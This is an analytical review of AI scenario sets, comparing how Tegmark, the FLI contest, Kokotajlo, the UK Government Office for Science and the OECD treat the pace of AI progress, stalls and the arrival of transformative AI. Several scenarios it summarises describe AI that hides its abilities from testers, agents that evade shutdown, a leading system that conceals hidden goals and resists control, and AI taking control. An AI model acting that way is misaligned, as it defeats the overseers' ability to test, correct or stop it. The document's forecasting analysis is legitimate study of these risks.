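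The scenarios closest to a plateau are those in which someone halts technological progress. In the 1984 scenario, the state does this. In Gatekeeper, a superintelligent AI does it because its makers gave it the goal of preventing any second superintelligence with as little interference as possible. Robots slightly less intelligent than humans are common in Gatekeeper, and technological progress never resumes. Gatekeeper meets the strict threshold because its most capable AI is superintelligent, even though the machines people deal with every day are less capable than humans.

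The scenarios without superintelligence are harder to code. In Reversion, AI reaches neither threshold by the end because people have given up the technology altogether. In 1984, AI may already have been as capable as a typical office worker when it was banned, so it is unclear whether it reached the broad threshold. Egalitarian Utopia has uploads (human minds running on computers), and whether they count as AI depends on the definition.

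Tegmark discusses the speed of arrival in the chapter before the scenarios. He expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves itself, to produce a single world power if it is rapid and to leave many powers if it takes years or decades. He also explains why general AI might exist for a while without setting off an explosion. If an hour of human-level work from it cost a million dollars, companies would go on paying people to improve it. The explosion could start only once engineers had brought the cost well below a programmer's wage. Until then, AI would already have met the broad threshold, regardless of cost. None of the twelve scenarios covers these possibilities as a separate branch, and none has dates.

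### A contest with the arrival built in

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark helped to found, ran its *Worldbuilding competition* for hopeful visions of 2045. The rules required that general AI had existed for at least five years by then, so entrants could choose any arrival date up to 2040. The rules also specified an uneasy balance of power between the United States, the European Union and China, and no major wars or other global catastrophes. Teams from 44 countries submitted 144 entries, and the judges picked 20 finalists.

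Each team in the FLI Worldbuilding Contest wrote a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one statistic for every year, and two stories about a day in someone's life. A joint team from two Cambridge University research centres, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), won a second prize with a world called Meraki. According to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest*, general AI has existed for five years in Meraki, and a nearly worldwide system called the Cores helps countries coordinate.

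The contest is a conditional set. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* explains the reasons for its rules. The organisers wanted entrants to concentrate on how the world could avoid wars, catastrophes and sudden shifts of power as general AI arrived, because they expected these to be the challenges of the near future. They also thought films and news media paid too much attention to bad outcomes.

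Critics replying to the post called the rules implausible, mostly because they made the world change too little. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of general AI, and so thought the world could not still be recognizable five years later. An organiser answered that the scenario was meant to be "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting", and that keeping the rest of the world familiar was a way of "varying one thing at a time".

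Another commenter defended the five-year gap using one definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two years. Doubling in eight years means growth of about 9% a year. If general AI is defined as the AI that exists when growth reaches 9%, halfway through that doubling, four more years pass before the two-year doubling begins. More than six years would then separate general AI from a technological singularity, the point at which change becomes too fast to follow. The critic answered that even this slower version would disrupt world politics far more than the rules allowed.

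The other omission, a late arrival of general AI, got less attention. In *Imagine a World*, a Future of Life Institute podcast about the winning entries, the creator of one world said that general AI would probably come much more slowly than in the entry, and that humanity would probably survive because of that slowness. The contest rules excluded this slower future. That was reasonable for a contest about living with general AI, but the entries cannot help anyone plan for its late arrival.

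### One path, written a year at a time

In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, described a single path from 2022 to 2026. He wrote 2022 as realistically as he could, then took that year as given and wrote 2023, and so on. He thought most stories about the future start from the ending and arrange events to reach it. He hoped that writing concrete details would reveal which ideas were implausible.

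In the story, companies train models of about half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2023, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Models stop growing substantially in 2024, and the excitement fades. In 2025, developers improve them by letting them work for longer before answering, and AI matches human experts at the negotiation board game Diplomacy. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026, but they haven't yet accelerated economic growth. The cost of training a model of a given size falls a hundredfold between 2020 and 2025, tenfold from better methods and tenfold from cheaper computing.

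Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" neither varies the arrival date nor assumes arrival from the start, because the published story ends in 2026, before any AI meets either threshold. It reads as a continuation of existing trends, although Kokotajlo assumed somewhat faster near-term progress than the forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on which he based his cost figures.

Kokotajlo's story stops in 2026. He later explained that his median date for advanced AI had been about 2029 and that in his unfinished draft of 2027, AI takes control from humans. He had noticed that readers who expected advanced AI to be more than twenty years away found the story about right, unaware of where it was heading. A story that stops in 2026 can fit either view, so it is weak evidence of what its author expected. In 2025 he published *AI 2027*, a longer scenario that reaches superhuman AI.

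The published part has held up well. Spicer's *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (February 2025) extracted and graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. His yearly figures add up to 19 correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct and 7 wrong, though his own totals for the last two categories are each one too low. Five of the seven wrong predictions were for 2024, the year furthest from when the scenario was written. He spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition.

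Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed the remaining predictions in an interview with Kokotajlo. Collier agreed that AI assistants had arrived on schedule and that developers had started running models for longer. Kokotajlo conceded that he had expected far more AI propaganda than he saw, and that developers had trained agents on coding, mathematics and web research rather than games. He had also expected new chip factories to relieve the chip shortage by 2024, which did not happen.

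The two reviewers disagree on whether models stopped growing in 2024. Spicer lists this among the most impressive predictions, whereas Collier points out that companies did train some bigger models. Kokotajlo also helped to judge his own work in the interview, which makes that assessment less independent. Still, both reviewers found him broadly right about the pace of the technology, and Spicer thought he had been, if anything, too cautious about what AI could do. This record covers only the move from chatbots to assistants, so it is much weaker evidence about the takeover he had drafted for 2027, which depends on AI speeding up its own development.

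| Set | Publisher | Date | Horizon year | Branches present | Transformative AI by the horizon | Stated cause of any stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Life 3.0*, twelve aftermath scenarios | Alfred A. Knopf | 2017 | None; covers the next 10,000 years | Speed unclear; imposed halts (Gatekeeper, 1984), return to earlier technology (Reversion). Not conditional, but assumes that people could build superintelligence | Strict threshold: eight scenarios; unclear in Egalitarian Utopia. Broad threshold: the same eight; none in Reversion; unclear in the other three | Ban by a surveillance state (1984); an AI that blocks progress (Gatekeeper) |
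| *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* | Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence | 2018 (English translation 2023) | None | Tentative: acceleration (singleton); others unclear, with a permanent ceiling in the upper-bound scenario | Both thresholds: singleton, multipolar; ecosystem depends on the version; none in upper-bound | Fundamental limit or prohibitive cost (upper-bound); treaties (multipolar, after the strict threshold) |
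| *What 2026 looks like* (single-path scenario) | LessWrong, an online forum | August 2021 | 2026 | Tentative: continuation | Neither threshold | No stall; model size levels off in 2024 |
| *Worldbuilding competition* (conditional set) | Future of Life Institute | 2022 | 2045 | Unclear; every entry has general AI by 2040 | Broad threshold: all entries. Strict threshold: unclear | No stall; the rules exclude it |

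## The UK Government Office for Science scenarios of 2023 and 2026

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote five scenarios for 2030 in 2023 and five more in 2026. It chose a specific year so that government departments could test policies against the scenarios, whereas Takahashi and Tegmark, whose scenarios nobody had to budget for, could leave the arrival of general AI undated. Both GO-Science sets score the ability of the best AI systems from 1 to 5 and use a separate scale for how widely people use them, which makes them easier to code than most earlier sets. GO-Science used much the same method both times, so comparing the sets gives a fair idea of how its view of slow progress changed in under three years.

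### How the Office made the first set

The Office consulted experts and reviewed evidence between April and September 2023. It worked quickly to inform the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted that November, and it warned that it might have missed some perspectives. Its October 2023 paper, *Future risks of frontier AI*, contains short versions of all five scenarios. ("Frontier AI" is the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models.) The full report, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025.

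The 2026 edition gives two dates for the earlier report, April 2025 in its foreword and April 2024 on the contents page of the Government Office for Science's PDF version. The relevant year for coding the first set is 2023, because its evidence ends that October, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. The full report came out eighteen months later.

GO-Science grouped 27 uncertainties into five: what AI can do, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and whether countries cooperate. It then wrote two extreme outcomes for each. At the low end of capability, AI improves gradually, responds only when prompted, and cannot improve itself. At the high end, it is an initial form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that sets its own goals and acts without human input, even in the physical world.

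Five uncertainties with two outcomes each gave 32 combinations. The team checked the outcomes in pairs and removed the incoherent combinations, which left thirteen. A vote among experts then helped to pick five that seemed diverse and interesting enough. The Office did not ask the experts to pick the most likely ones. After the vote, it replaced the two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty with scores from 1 to 5, so some of the final scenarios lie between the outcomes that the experts had compared.

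The Office also narrowed the set before anyone voted. It left out new British policies, so that officials could add their own and see what changed, and it left out futures that were largely benign. It also separated uncertain developments from those it considered much more certain, such as the most advanced models becoming more capable over the next few years. Models had improved as companies trained them with more data and computing power, and industry experts expected the next generation to use about ten times as much computing power. The Office assumed this improvement in all five scenarios, so none of the 32 combinations included a stall that began in 2023.

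### AI in 2030, as seen from 2023

Two of the first five scenarios have the top score of 5 for capability. One is Unpredictable Advanced AI, in which progress is steady for most of the decade and people still supervise most systems. In the late 2020s, open-source developers combine several AI systems with software tools to produce autonomous agents. Given a task, an agent works out a strategy, sets sub-goals and learns new skills. It may also hijack other people's data and computers to finish the job. Academics use the agents to make rapid discoveries, while criminals use them for cyberattacks. By 2030, intelligence services have begun to notice terrorists trying to develop biological weapons with them.

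In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, a large technology company sells a service it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The system has a long-term memory, makes multi-step plans and appears able to complete almost any cognitive task without specific training. Cautious tests suggest that it may be able to improve itself, but the testers do not fully trust their results because the system might recognise a test and hide its abilities.

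The AI Disrupts the Workforce scenario has a capability score of 4, but its systems are relatively narrow. Computing power and good data are scarce, so companies fine-tune general models for particular tasks. They also learn to connect AI to robots and vehicles. Automation removes jobs in fields such as IT, accounting and transport. The most extreme effects are still confined to some sectors in 2030, although the public backlash is fierce.

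In AI "Wild West", which has a score of 3, AI improves moderately, mostly at producing content. Anyone can clone a voice, make long, high-quality videos or generate text that nobody can identify as machine-made. Many kinds of developers compete, including some in authoritarian states, and the police cannot keep up with fraud.

### AI Disappoints

In the slowest scenario, which scores 1, developers fail to get far beyond what AI could do in 2023 during the rest of the 2020s. Systems write better text but still make factual mistakes. They struggle with complex reasoning and other tasks that take several steps, cannot reliably produce high-quality video, and usually need close supervision. By 2030 only organisations that have overcome the practical obstacles use semi-autonomous agents.

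The Office had listed four developments that could make the existing approach to building AI falter: too little computing power even for the leading companies, an end to the gains from larger models, a shortage of high-quality training data, and slower adoption than expected. AI Disappoints relies mainly on the last two. Good data runs short, and problems with accuracy prove hard to fix. Businesses find that their records are too disorganised for AI and that they lack people who can fix this. Investors lose interest and move their money to nuclear fusion and quantum computing, where breakthroughs are beginning. Some companies stop mentioning that their products contain AI because the label might hurt sales.

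In AI Disappoints, slow progress gives safety researchers time to make several breakthroughs before the systems change again. The scenario therefore has a high safety score of 4, but it has the lowest score for access. The experts the Office consulted thought low capability fitted best with weaker safety and more open access. They reasoned that open-source developers would catch up if the big laboratories ran out of improvements, and that many modest systems would be hard to police. The scenario officials received is thus an unusual version of slow progress by the experts' account, although each of its parts is plausible.

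Unlike the other four, the scenario raises the question of what will end Britain's weak productivity growth if AI contributes little. Another question it raises is whether work on existing AI risks would lose momentum once attention moved elsewhere.

AI Disappoints is hard to code because it falls near the line between a stall and a slowdown. The remark that developers could not innovate far beyond current capabilities describes a stall, and Hobbs and colleagues allow for simple agents in their stall scenario. But the Office writes that AI has improved somewhat, that the frontier is just moving beyond generative AI, and that improvement is part of the background to every scenario. On balance it is a slowdown. A reader who codes it as a stall must conclude that the Office depicted a stall in 2023 and had removed it by 2026.

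### The 2026 set

The Government Office for Science wrote the 2026 scenarios with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It kept the five uncertainties from 2023 with small changes and added labour displacement as a sixth, because reviewers had pointed out that the old scale for AI use mixed up how widely people use AI with its effect on jobs. The Office updated the scales and rewrote the five scenarios, replacing one entirely, but did not repeat the 2023 process of generating combinations of outcomes, shortlisting them and voting.

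It also grouped the scenarios by the pace of AI progress for the first time. The five scenarios follow three trajectories, and those on the same trajectory differ in politics, adoption and jobs.

Progress slows in the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios. AI outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check whether an answer is right, such as programming and cybersecurity. In other fields, it handles well-defined tasks about as well as a competent human assistant. Groups of agents plan work together and check one another's results. Skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended problems, and they sometimes need to step in to help the systems. AI speeds up research on AI but does not fully automate it.

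Progress slows after 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, it slows because of shortages of computing power, limits to existing designs and a lack of good data for specialised work. In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict slows it by disrupting the supply of chips. The market value of AI companies falls in both scenarios in 2028. In Slow Burn, the fall ruins many start-ups and cuts British business investment but does not cause a recession. Most of the market has recovered by 2030, though developers now put more effort into turning existing models into products.

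The two worlds otherwise have little in common. In Slow Burn, law, public opposition and cautious managers tightly restrict AI, and firms adopt it about as fast as they adopted electricity in the early twentieth century. Adoption in Open Frontier resembles the spread of the internet, because models anyone can download are nearly as good as the best. Open Frontier is unsafe despite its slow progress, because criminals also download these models and operators sometimes lose control of agents, which go on to gather resources and evade attempts to shut them down.

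**Progress continues.** In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. It far outperforms experts in fields where results can be checked, and it completes tasks that might take an experienced person a month or longer. It usually still needs high-level direction. AI agents do a large share of AI research, but returns diminish as data and computing power run short.

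Almost all the difference between these two scenarios comes from how people respond to the same technology. In Augmented Growth, the law and social preferences keep people involved in most decisions. Firms use AI to produce more, unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate whatever roles can be done remotely, and only half of the people they replace find new work. Unemployment rises to recession levels. Profits flow to two American companies, and falling consumer demand cancels out nearly all of Britain's expected growth.

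In the Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Automated AI research has set off rapid rounds of self-improvement, and the systems learn continuously and coordinate faster than anyone can follow. The leading system has acquired hidden goals during training. It resists human control and conceals this from its operators, who dismiss the warning signs, partly because the United States is in a race with China.

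The labels for pace are the Office's own, and by a rough calculation even "progress continues" could be a slowdown. A month of work is roughly 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from the 12 hours that METR measured in February 2026. If those doublings took until the end of 2030, each would take about fifteen months, which is about half the speed of the seven-month trend that the Office also cites. On the slow trajectory, AI completes software tasks that take people "days", which is barely more than in February 2026.

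The comparison is approximate, because "a month or longer" sets only a minimum. METR also counts tasks that models complete half the time, whereas errors are rare in the scenarios where progress continues. The Office states, too, that it did not extrapolate from any single benchmark. Its labels are still the better guide for coding the scenarios, because the Office based them on several kinds of evidence.

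### The two sets side by side

An annex to the 2026 report matches each new scenario with its closest predecessor. The table below lists these pairs with the Office's scores from each edition, the older score first.

| 2023 scenario → 2026 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints → Slow Burn | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 (2 in the annex) | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
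| AI "Wild West" → Open Frontier | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce → Transformation Economy | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge → Take-Off | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI, merged into Take-Off | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Augmented Growth, new in 2026 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The Office gave its 2026 scenarios lower AI capability scores than its 2023 ones, although its descriptions suggest it had become less sceptical about AI. The average score fell from 3.6 to 2.6, and the number of scenarios scoring 5 fell from two to one. Open Frontier (2026) scores two points lower than the "Wild West" (2023), but its AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in several fields, while the AI in the "Wild West" mainly makes convincing videos and text. Transformation Economy (2026) scores a point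 below AI Disrupts the Workforce (2023), even though its AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and the older scenario has only narrow systems.

This is because the Office changed the scale between editions. It defines each score relative to the state of AI at the time of writing and to what could plausibly happen by 2030. In 2023 the lowest score meant a system that answers questions under human supervision. In 2026 it means a system that automates many digital tasks and supports scientific discoveries, which the Office expects to be substantially better than the systems of 2026. A score of 1 in the new set may well describe stronger AI than a score of 3 or even 4 in the old one. The scores therefore can't be meaningfully compared across editions or averaged, and the last paragraph did so only for illustration.

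The 2026 report also has small inconsistencies. The Slow Burn narrative has an access score of 3, while the annex says that the Office raised it from 1 to 2. The web version's written descriptions of the charts also differ from some narratives. For example, they put security in Slow Burn at about 5, while the narrative has 4. The annex mentions neither the lower capability score of Transformation Economy nor the lower use score of Take-Off. None of these differences affects which branch a scenario belongs to.

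### Why AI Disappoints disappeared

The Office explains in the annex that Slow Burn better reflects how AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", even if the most advanced capabilities take longer to arrive. Developers could still find new ways to build existing systems into products and workplaces, even if those systems do not improve radically. The Office lowered the use score from 2 to 1 to show the least adoption it considered plausible by 2030.

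Events since 2023 support part of this argument. According to the Office, models had learned to reason through problems step by step and to work as agents, so AI in 2026 had already surpassed much of what AI Disappoints described for 2030. Keeping the old scenario would have meant asking officials to plan for a decline in AI capabilities.

The argument about products is a weaker reason to omit a stall. Companies could spend four years building better products from the models of 2026 while the models stayed the same, and that would be a stall even though use grew. The boundary is not sharp, because some of what the Office calls product work, such as connecting a model to tools, does extend what a system can do. Slow Burn still allows for disappointment in the ordinary sense, since AI provides minimal economic uplift in it and the Office suggests that AI's economic legacy could remain as modest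 as that of information technology in the 1990s.

The Office's evidence also allows for a stall in AI progress. The Office reports that public human-written text may run out before 2030, that progress may slow if the growth of computing power does, and that the design behind current models may have fundamental limits. At one point it considers constraints "high enough to stall progress", which would let open models catch up with the best models. One of its outside advisers was Hamish Hobbs, whose OECD paper does include a scenario in which progress stalls. The Office notes that its advisers do not necessarily share the views in the report.

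Its first key finding is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. The scenarios are not evidence for this, because even the lowest score on the capability scale represents an increase. The evidence has to come from the research and expert consultation behind the scale.

Officials who want to examine a stall in AI progress could add one themselves. The Office recommends testing plans against shocks, including the possible end of trends that people expect to continue, such as the dominance of the large technology companies. A department could also ask what would happen if models stopped improving in 2027, but it would have to work out the answer without help from the five scenarios.

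The Department of Health and Social Care, by contrast, treated highly capable AI as a baseline when it adapted the set, and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that advanced AI would exist in any case and that the open question was how the British health system would deploy it. The original set covered three speeds of AI progress, while the adapted version was nearly conditional on advanced AI. That suits an exercise about the pressures powerful AI would create, but it leaves out Slow Burn, in which public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare. A hospital that had counted on savings from AI would be most exposed in that scenario.

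### Which scenarios reach transformative AI

Three of the five 2026 scenarios pass the broad threshold by 2030: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Only Take-Off passes the strict one. The Office's glossary defines AGI as human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks, and by that definition the same three scenarios contain AGI, although the Office advises policymakers not to fixate on the term.

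The slow scenarios are closer to the broad threshold than they may seem. The Office's summary says that AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, but does not specify how many more it performs equally well. Where people remain better, the comparison is usually with skilled people, while the broad threshold requires only the level of a typical person. Slow Burn and Open Frontier still fall short because AI in both lacks key cognitive abilities and needs regular human intervention. A small improvement in reliability after 2030 could be enough to bring them to the threshold.

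The first set is harder to count. Advanced AI on a Knife Edge passes the broad threshold if the company's claim holds up. It probably does not pass the strict one, because a system that can attempt almost any task need not outperform experts at it, and researchers in the story fear superintelligence as a possible next step. Unpredictable Advanced AI has the same capability score, on a scale that ends at an initial AGI, but its narrative describes only agents that complete a wide range of tasks. It probably passes the broad threshold, mainly because of its score.

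The score alone does not settle whether AI Disrupts the Workforce depicts AGI. Its score of 4 looks close to AGI, but its systems are specialised and their largest effects are limited to some sectors, so they do not do most human cognitive work. Nor does the scenario have, by 2030, a collection of narrow systems large enough that together they could arguably amount to AGI.

Two of the five scenarios in the 2023 set pass the broad threshold for transformative AI, though one of the two is uncertain. Three of the five in the 2026 set pass it, and the other two are slowdowns. Only one scenario, in the 2026 set, passes the strict threshold.

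### Experts' dates and missing probabilities

The experts whom the Office consulted in 2023 gave dates for an initial AGI that ranged "from 2025 to 2070 to never", according to *Future risks of frontier AI*. Several people at leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years, while other experts did not consider it possible at all. The Office notes that this was not a representative survey. It also cites surveys from 2011 to 2022 in which the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI fell between 2040 and 2068.

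The Office had reasons to discount the earliest dates, noting that many of those who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in saying so and that independent experts could rarely examine the inner workings of the leading models. But the scenario set ends in 2030, so it cannot show the difference between expecting AGI in 2070 and never expecting it.

The Office chose the scenarios for contrast and usefulness, and neither set attaches probabilities to them. Three scenarios in five contain AGI by 2030, but this does not mean that AGI by 2030 has a 60% chance.

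The 2023 paper comes close to giving a probability for one claim that bears on a stall. The Office called it "almost certain", which means 95 to 100% on the paper's probability scale, that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years, provided that developers continued to have the data, computing power, funding and skills they needed. A stall would probably begin with the loss of one of these, so the estimate covers the cases in which a stall was unlikely anyway. It does not include the probability that the supply of money or data would fail.

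| Set | Publisher | Date | Horizon year | Branches present | Transformative AI by the horizon | Stated cause of any stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2030 Scenarios* | Government Office for Science | Written in 2023; full report published April 2025 | 2030 | Slowdown (AI Disappoints, close to a stall), continuation (AI "Wild West"; tentatively AI Disrupts the Workforce), acceleration (Unpredictable Advanced AI, Advanced AI on a Knife Edge); no stall | Broad threshold: Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, probably Unpredictable Advanced AI. Strict threshold: none | No stall; slowdown from scarce data, persistent errors and weak adoption |
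| *AI Scenarios 2030* | Government Office for Science | June 2026 | 2030 | Slowdown (Slow Burn, Open Frontier), continuation (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy), acceleration (Take-Off); no stall | Broad threshold: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy, Take-Off. Strict threshold: Take-Off | No stall; slowdown after 2028 from limits on computing, design and data (Slow Burn) or conflict that disrupts chip supply (Open Frontier) |

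## The OECD's four trajectories to 2030

Hobbs and colleagues published their OECD working paper on 3 February 2026. In its first scenario, the best AI models stop improving soon after 2025, while companies keep building products with them and more people use them. The British scenarios of June 2026 include no such stall. The British team gave continuing product work as one reason to drop its most disappointing scenario, whereas Hobbs and colleagues treat products and capability as separate, so one can advance while the other stands still.

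The OECD's four scenarios (Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates) differ only in how fast AI capability grows. The OECD treats governments, markets and public opinion as possible causes of a faster or slower pace, and does not describe how each pace would affect jobs or politics.

### Nine abilities on one scale

The paper compares the scenarios using the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025. The OECD's education researchers had spent five years developing them with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts. They wanted a measure that officials could understand without knowing about AI tests, so they compared AI with human abilities. Level 1 covers problems that engineers solved long ago, such as the retrieval behind Google Search. At level 5, AI reproduces every aspect of the corresponding human ability.

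The OECD places an AI system at a level only if it shows most of that level's abilities consistently and reliably. According to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, language models barely reached level 3 for language in November 2024, because they still invented facts and reasoned poorly. Each rating is based on the best system of any kind, so the nine ratings don't describe any one system. The 3 for creativity is based on AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising strategies in games, while the experts put typical language models at 2.

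The table gives the scores that Hobbs and colleagues assign to each scenario in 2030.

| Ability | Late 2024 and Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own reasoning) and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
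| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Physical skills lag in every column because the OECD assumes that the abilities keep improving at roughly their present rates relative to one another. The scores are hypothetical, and the scale they use is still provisional. There are hardly any formal tests for social interaction and creativity, so the experts relied on judgement. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

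The starting point is also slightly out of date, because Hobbs and colleagues use the November 2024 ratings as the 2025 level, and developers released much stronger reasoning models and agents in between. If problem solving had already risen to 3 by the end of 2025, a score of 2 in 2030 would be a slight decline.

A second measure is task length, based on benchmarks in seven fields, three of which are in the next table. Each entry is the time a human expert would need for the longest tasks that AI in mid-2030 completes in more than half of attempts.

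| Kind of task | Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | over 1 month |
| Using a computer to reach a goal | 3 minutes | 3 hours | over 1 month | over 1 month |
| Driving without human help | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

The authors define a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, and their figures only add up if a day has 24 hours. A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month, so the 24 days of software work in Progress Continues would take one person nearly three and a half months. The scenario's written description mentions tasks of "roughly a month", which would be less work than that if it means a working month. The authors call the extrapolations indicative and do not extend them beyond one month, where they think task length stops being a useful measure.

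### How progress could stop

In Progress Stalls, the best AI of mid-2030 closely resembles the best AI of 2025. It has broad knowledge but still hallucinates. It solves some university-level mathematics but struggles with unfamiliar problems. It loses track of long tasks, so people have to write detailed instructions, supply the context and check the results. It cannot really learn from experience, and its memory works like a set of notes.

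Two things have to happen for this. First, the existing ways of improving AI hit hard limits, for which Hobbs and colleagues name three possible causes:

- Larger models, or more training in step-by-step reasoning, no longer bring much improvement.
- Developers cannot get enough computing power or data to continue scaling up.
- Investment in AI falls sharply.

Second, nobody finds a major new method to replace existing ones, as the transformer (the design behind current language models) and reasoning training once did. The OECD adds that public caution could stall development, or governments could do so, deliberately or by accident. Progress could also hit a technical ceiling despite heavy investment and wide public acceptance.

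The scenario's historical parallel is the passenger aircraft. Its speed rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. Air travel still kept spreading, as the use of AI does in the scenario.

The second condition is hard to meet. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months. Five more years at that rate would bring 7.5 halvings, so training in 2030 would achieve what would take about 180 times as much computing power with 2025 methods. No single idea was responsible for the trend. The transformer contributed a little over 10% of the gains, so a stall would require many lines of research to stop producing improvements.

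Progress from scaling and progress from better methods might stall together, however. One analysis cited in the paper found that the most important recent methods help very little in small models and bring substantial gains only at scale. If so, a halt in scaling would also slow the search for better methods. Another analysis found that limits on computing would not slow that search dramatically. How seriously to take the stall scenario depends largely on which analysis is right. Hobbs and colleagues think that some advances are likely by 2030 and that even disappointing methods will bring some improvement, which favours a slowdown over a complete stop.

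The scenario's plateau for software was soon out of date. The authors set it at about four hours by doubling a starting point of 137 minutes, although they also report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, already managed 217 minutes. By February 2026, when the paper was published, METR's figure was about 12 hours. The scenario covers much besides software, but anyone planning for a stall that begins in late 2026 can still use its explanation of the causes but should assume a higher plateau.

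### Slower, steady and faster progress

In the Progress Slows scenario, AI answers expert-level questions on any subject and is usually right. It handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days, such as arranging something online for a user. People still define the tasks and review important decisions, and robots rarely leave warehouses and laboratories. Progress slows because the easy discoveries have already been made. Bigger models bring smaller gains than developers hoped, and further scaling becomes harder as investors see lower returns. The OECD compares this to antibiotics, whose golden era from the 1940s to the 1960s ended once researchers had exhausted the existing methods of discovery.

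In Progress Continues, AI advances as remarkably from 2025 to 2030 as it did from 2020 to 2025. It outperforms professionals in many forms of structured reasoning and works towards goals within limits that people set. It still cannot learn continuously as a person does, but large working memories, databases and frequent retraining bring it fairly close. The parallel for this sustained progress is Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years for five decades.

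In the Progress Accelerates scenario, AI equals or surpasses people in most or all cognitive abilities. It learns on the job and can take on digital work of any length. Robots do complex work in many industries but mostly lag behind people. This progress comes from scaling, new breakthroughs and AI's contribution to AI research, much as new techniques made the cost of DNA sequencing fall faster and faster between 2000 and 2020.

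The timing depends heavily on the assumed 10% speed-up with each doubling, a figure the authors call "relatively arbitrary". At 30% the scenario would arrive in 2027, and at 3% in 2034. With no acceleration it would arrive in 2037, so Progress Continues would lead to the same outcome seven years after the set ends, unless energy shortages slow it down first.

AI abilities may improve at different rates, so each scenario has two variants. The stall's variants allow either better narrow problem solving or simple agents. In the slowdown, robots may become more adaptable (Simple Robots), or AI may be unable to handle groups of people and live conversation (Socially-Limited AI). Under continued progress, AI may fail to retain what it learns (Forgetful AI) or remain useful only on a computer (Digital-Only AI). The fast scenario's variants are AGI, in which robots also reach level 5, and Superintelligence,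 in which cognitive abilities exceed the top of the scale.

### What "plausible" means here

Hobbs and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible because the evidence does not rule any of them out. This is a weak standard, and much of their evidence supports opposing conclusions.

GPT-4.5, for example, was the largest model OpenAI had marketed, yet users rated it no higher than an updated GPT-4o, which cost a fifteenth as much per word of output. GPT-5 did no better in user ratings, but it scored 99.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 42% for GPT-4o. Some of the experts thought many users might not notice such gains because they may not give AI problems that hard. No one outside OpenAI knows how much computing power went into GPT-5, so its results are poor evidence about scaling either way.

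The outlook for inputs is also mixed. Estimates cited in the paper suggest that developers could train a model in 2030 with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. That training run might need 6 gigawatts, compared with about 20 for all American data centres, and companies will pay for it only if earlier models earn enough. The computing power used for reasoning training was growing tenfold a year, but that pace could last only until about 2026, when reasoning training would use nearly all the computing power available for training. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year.

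Acceleration depends partly on AI speeding up its own development, and trials have produced conflicting results on how much it helps programmers. In experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, developers with coding assistants completed 26% more tasks. In another trial, experienced developers took about 20% longer with AI, although they believed it had saved them time. That trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about newer ones.

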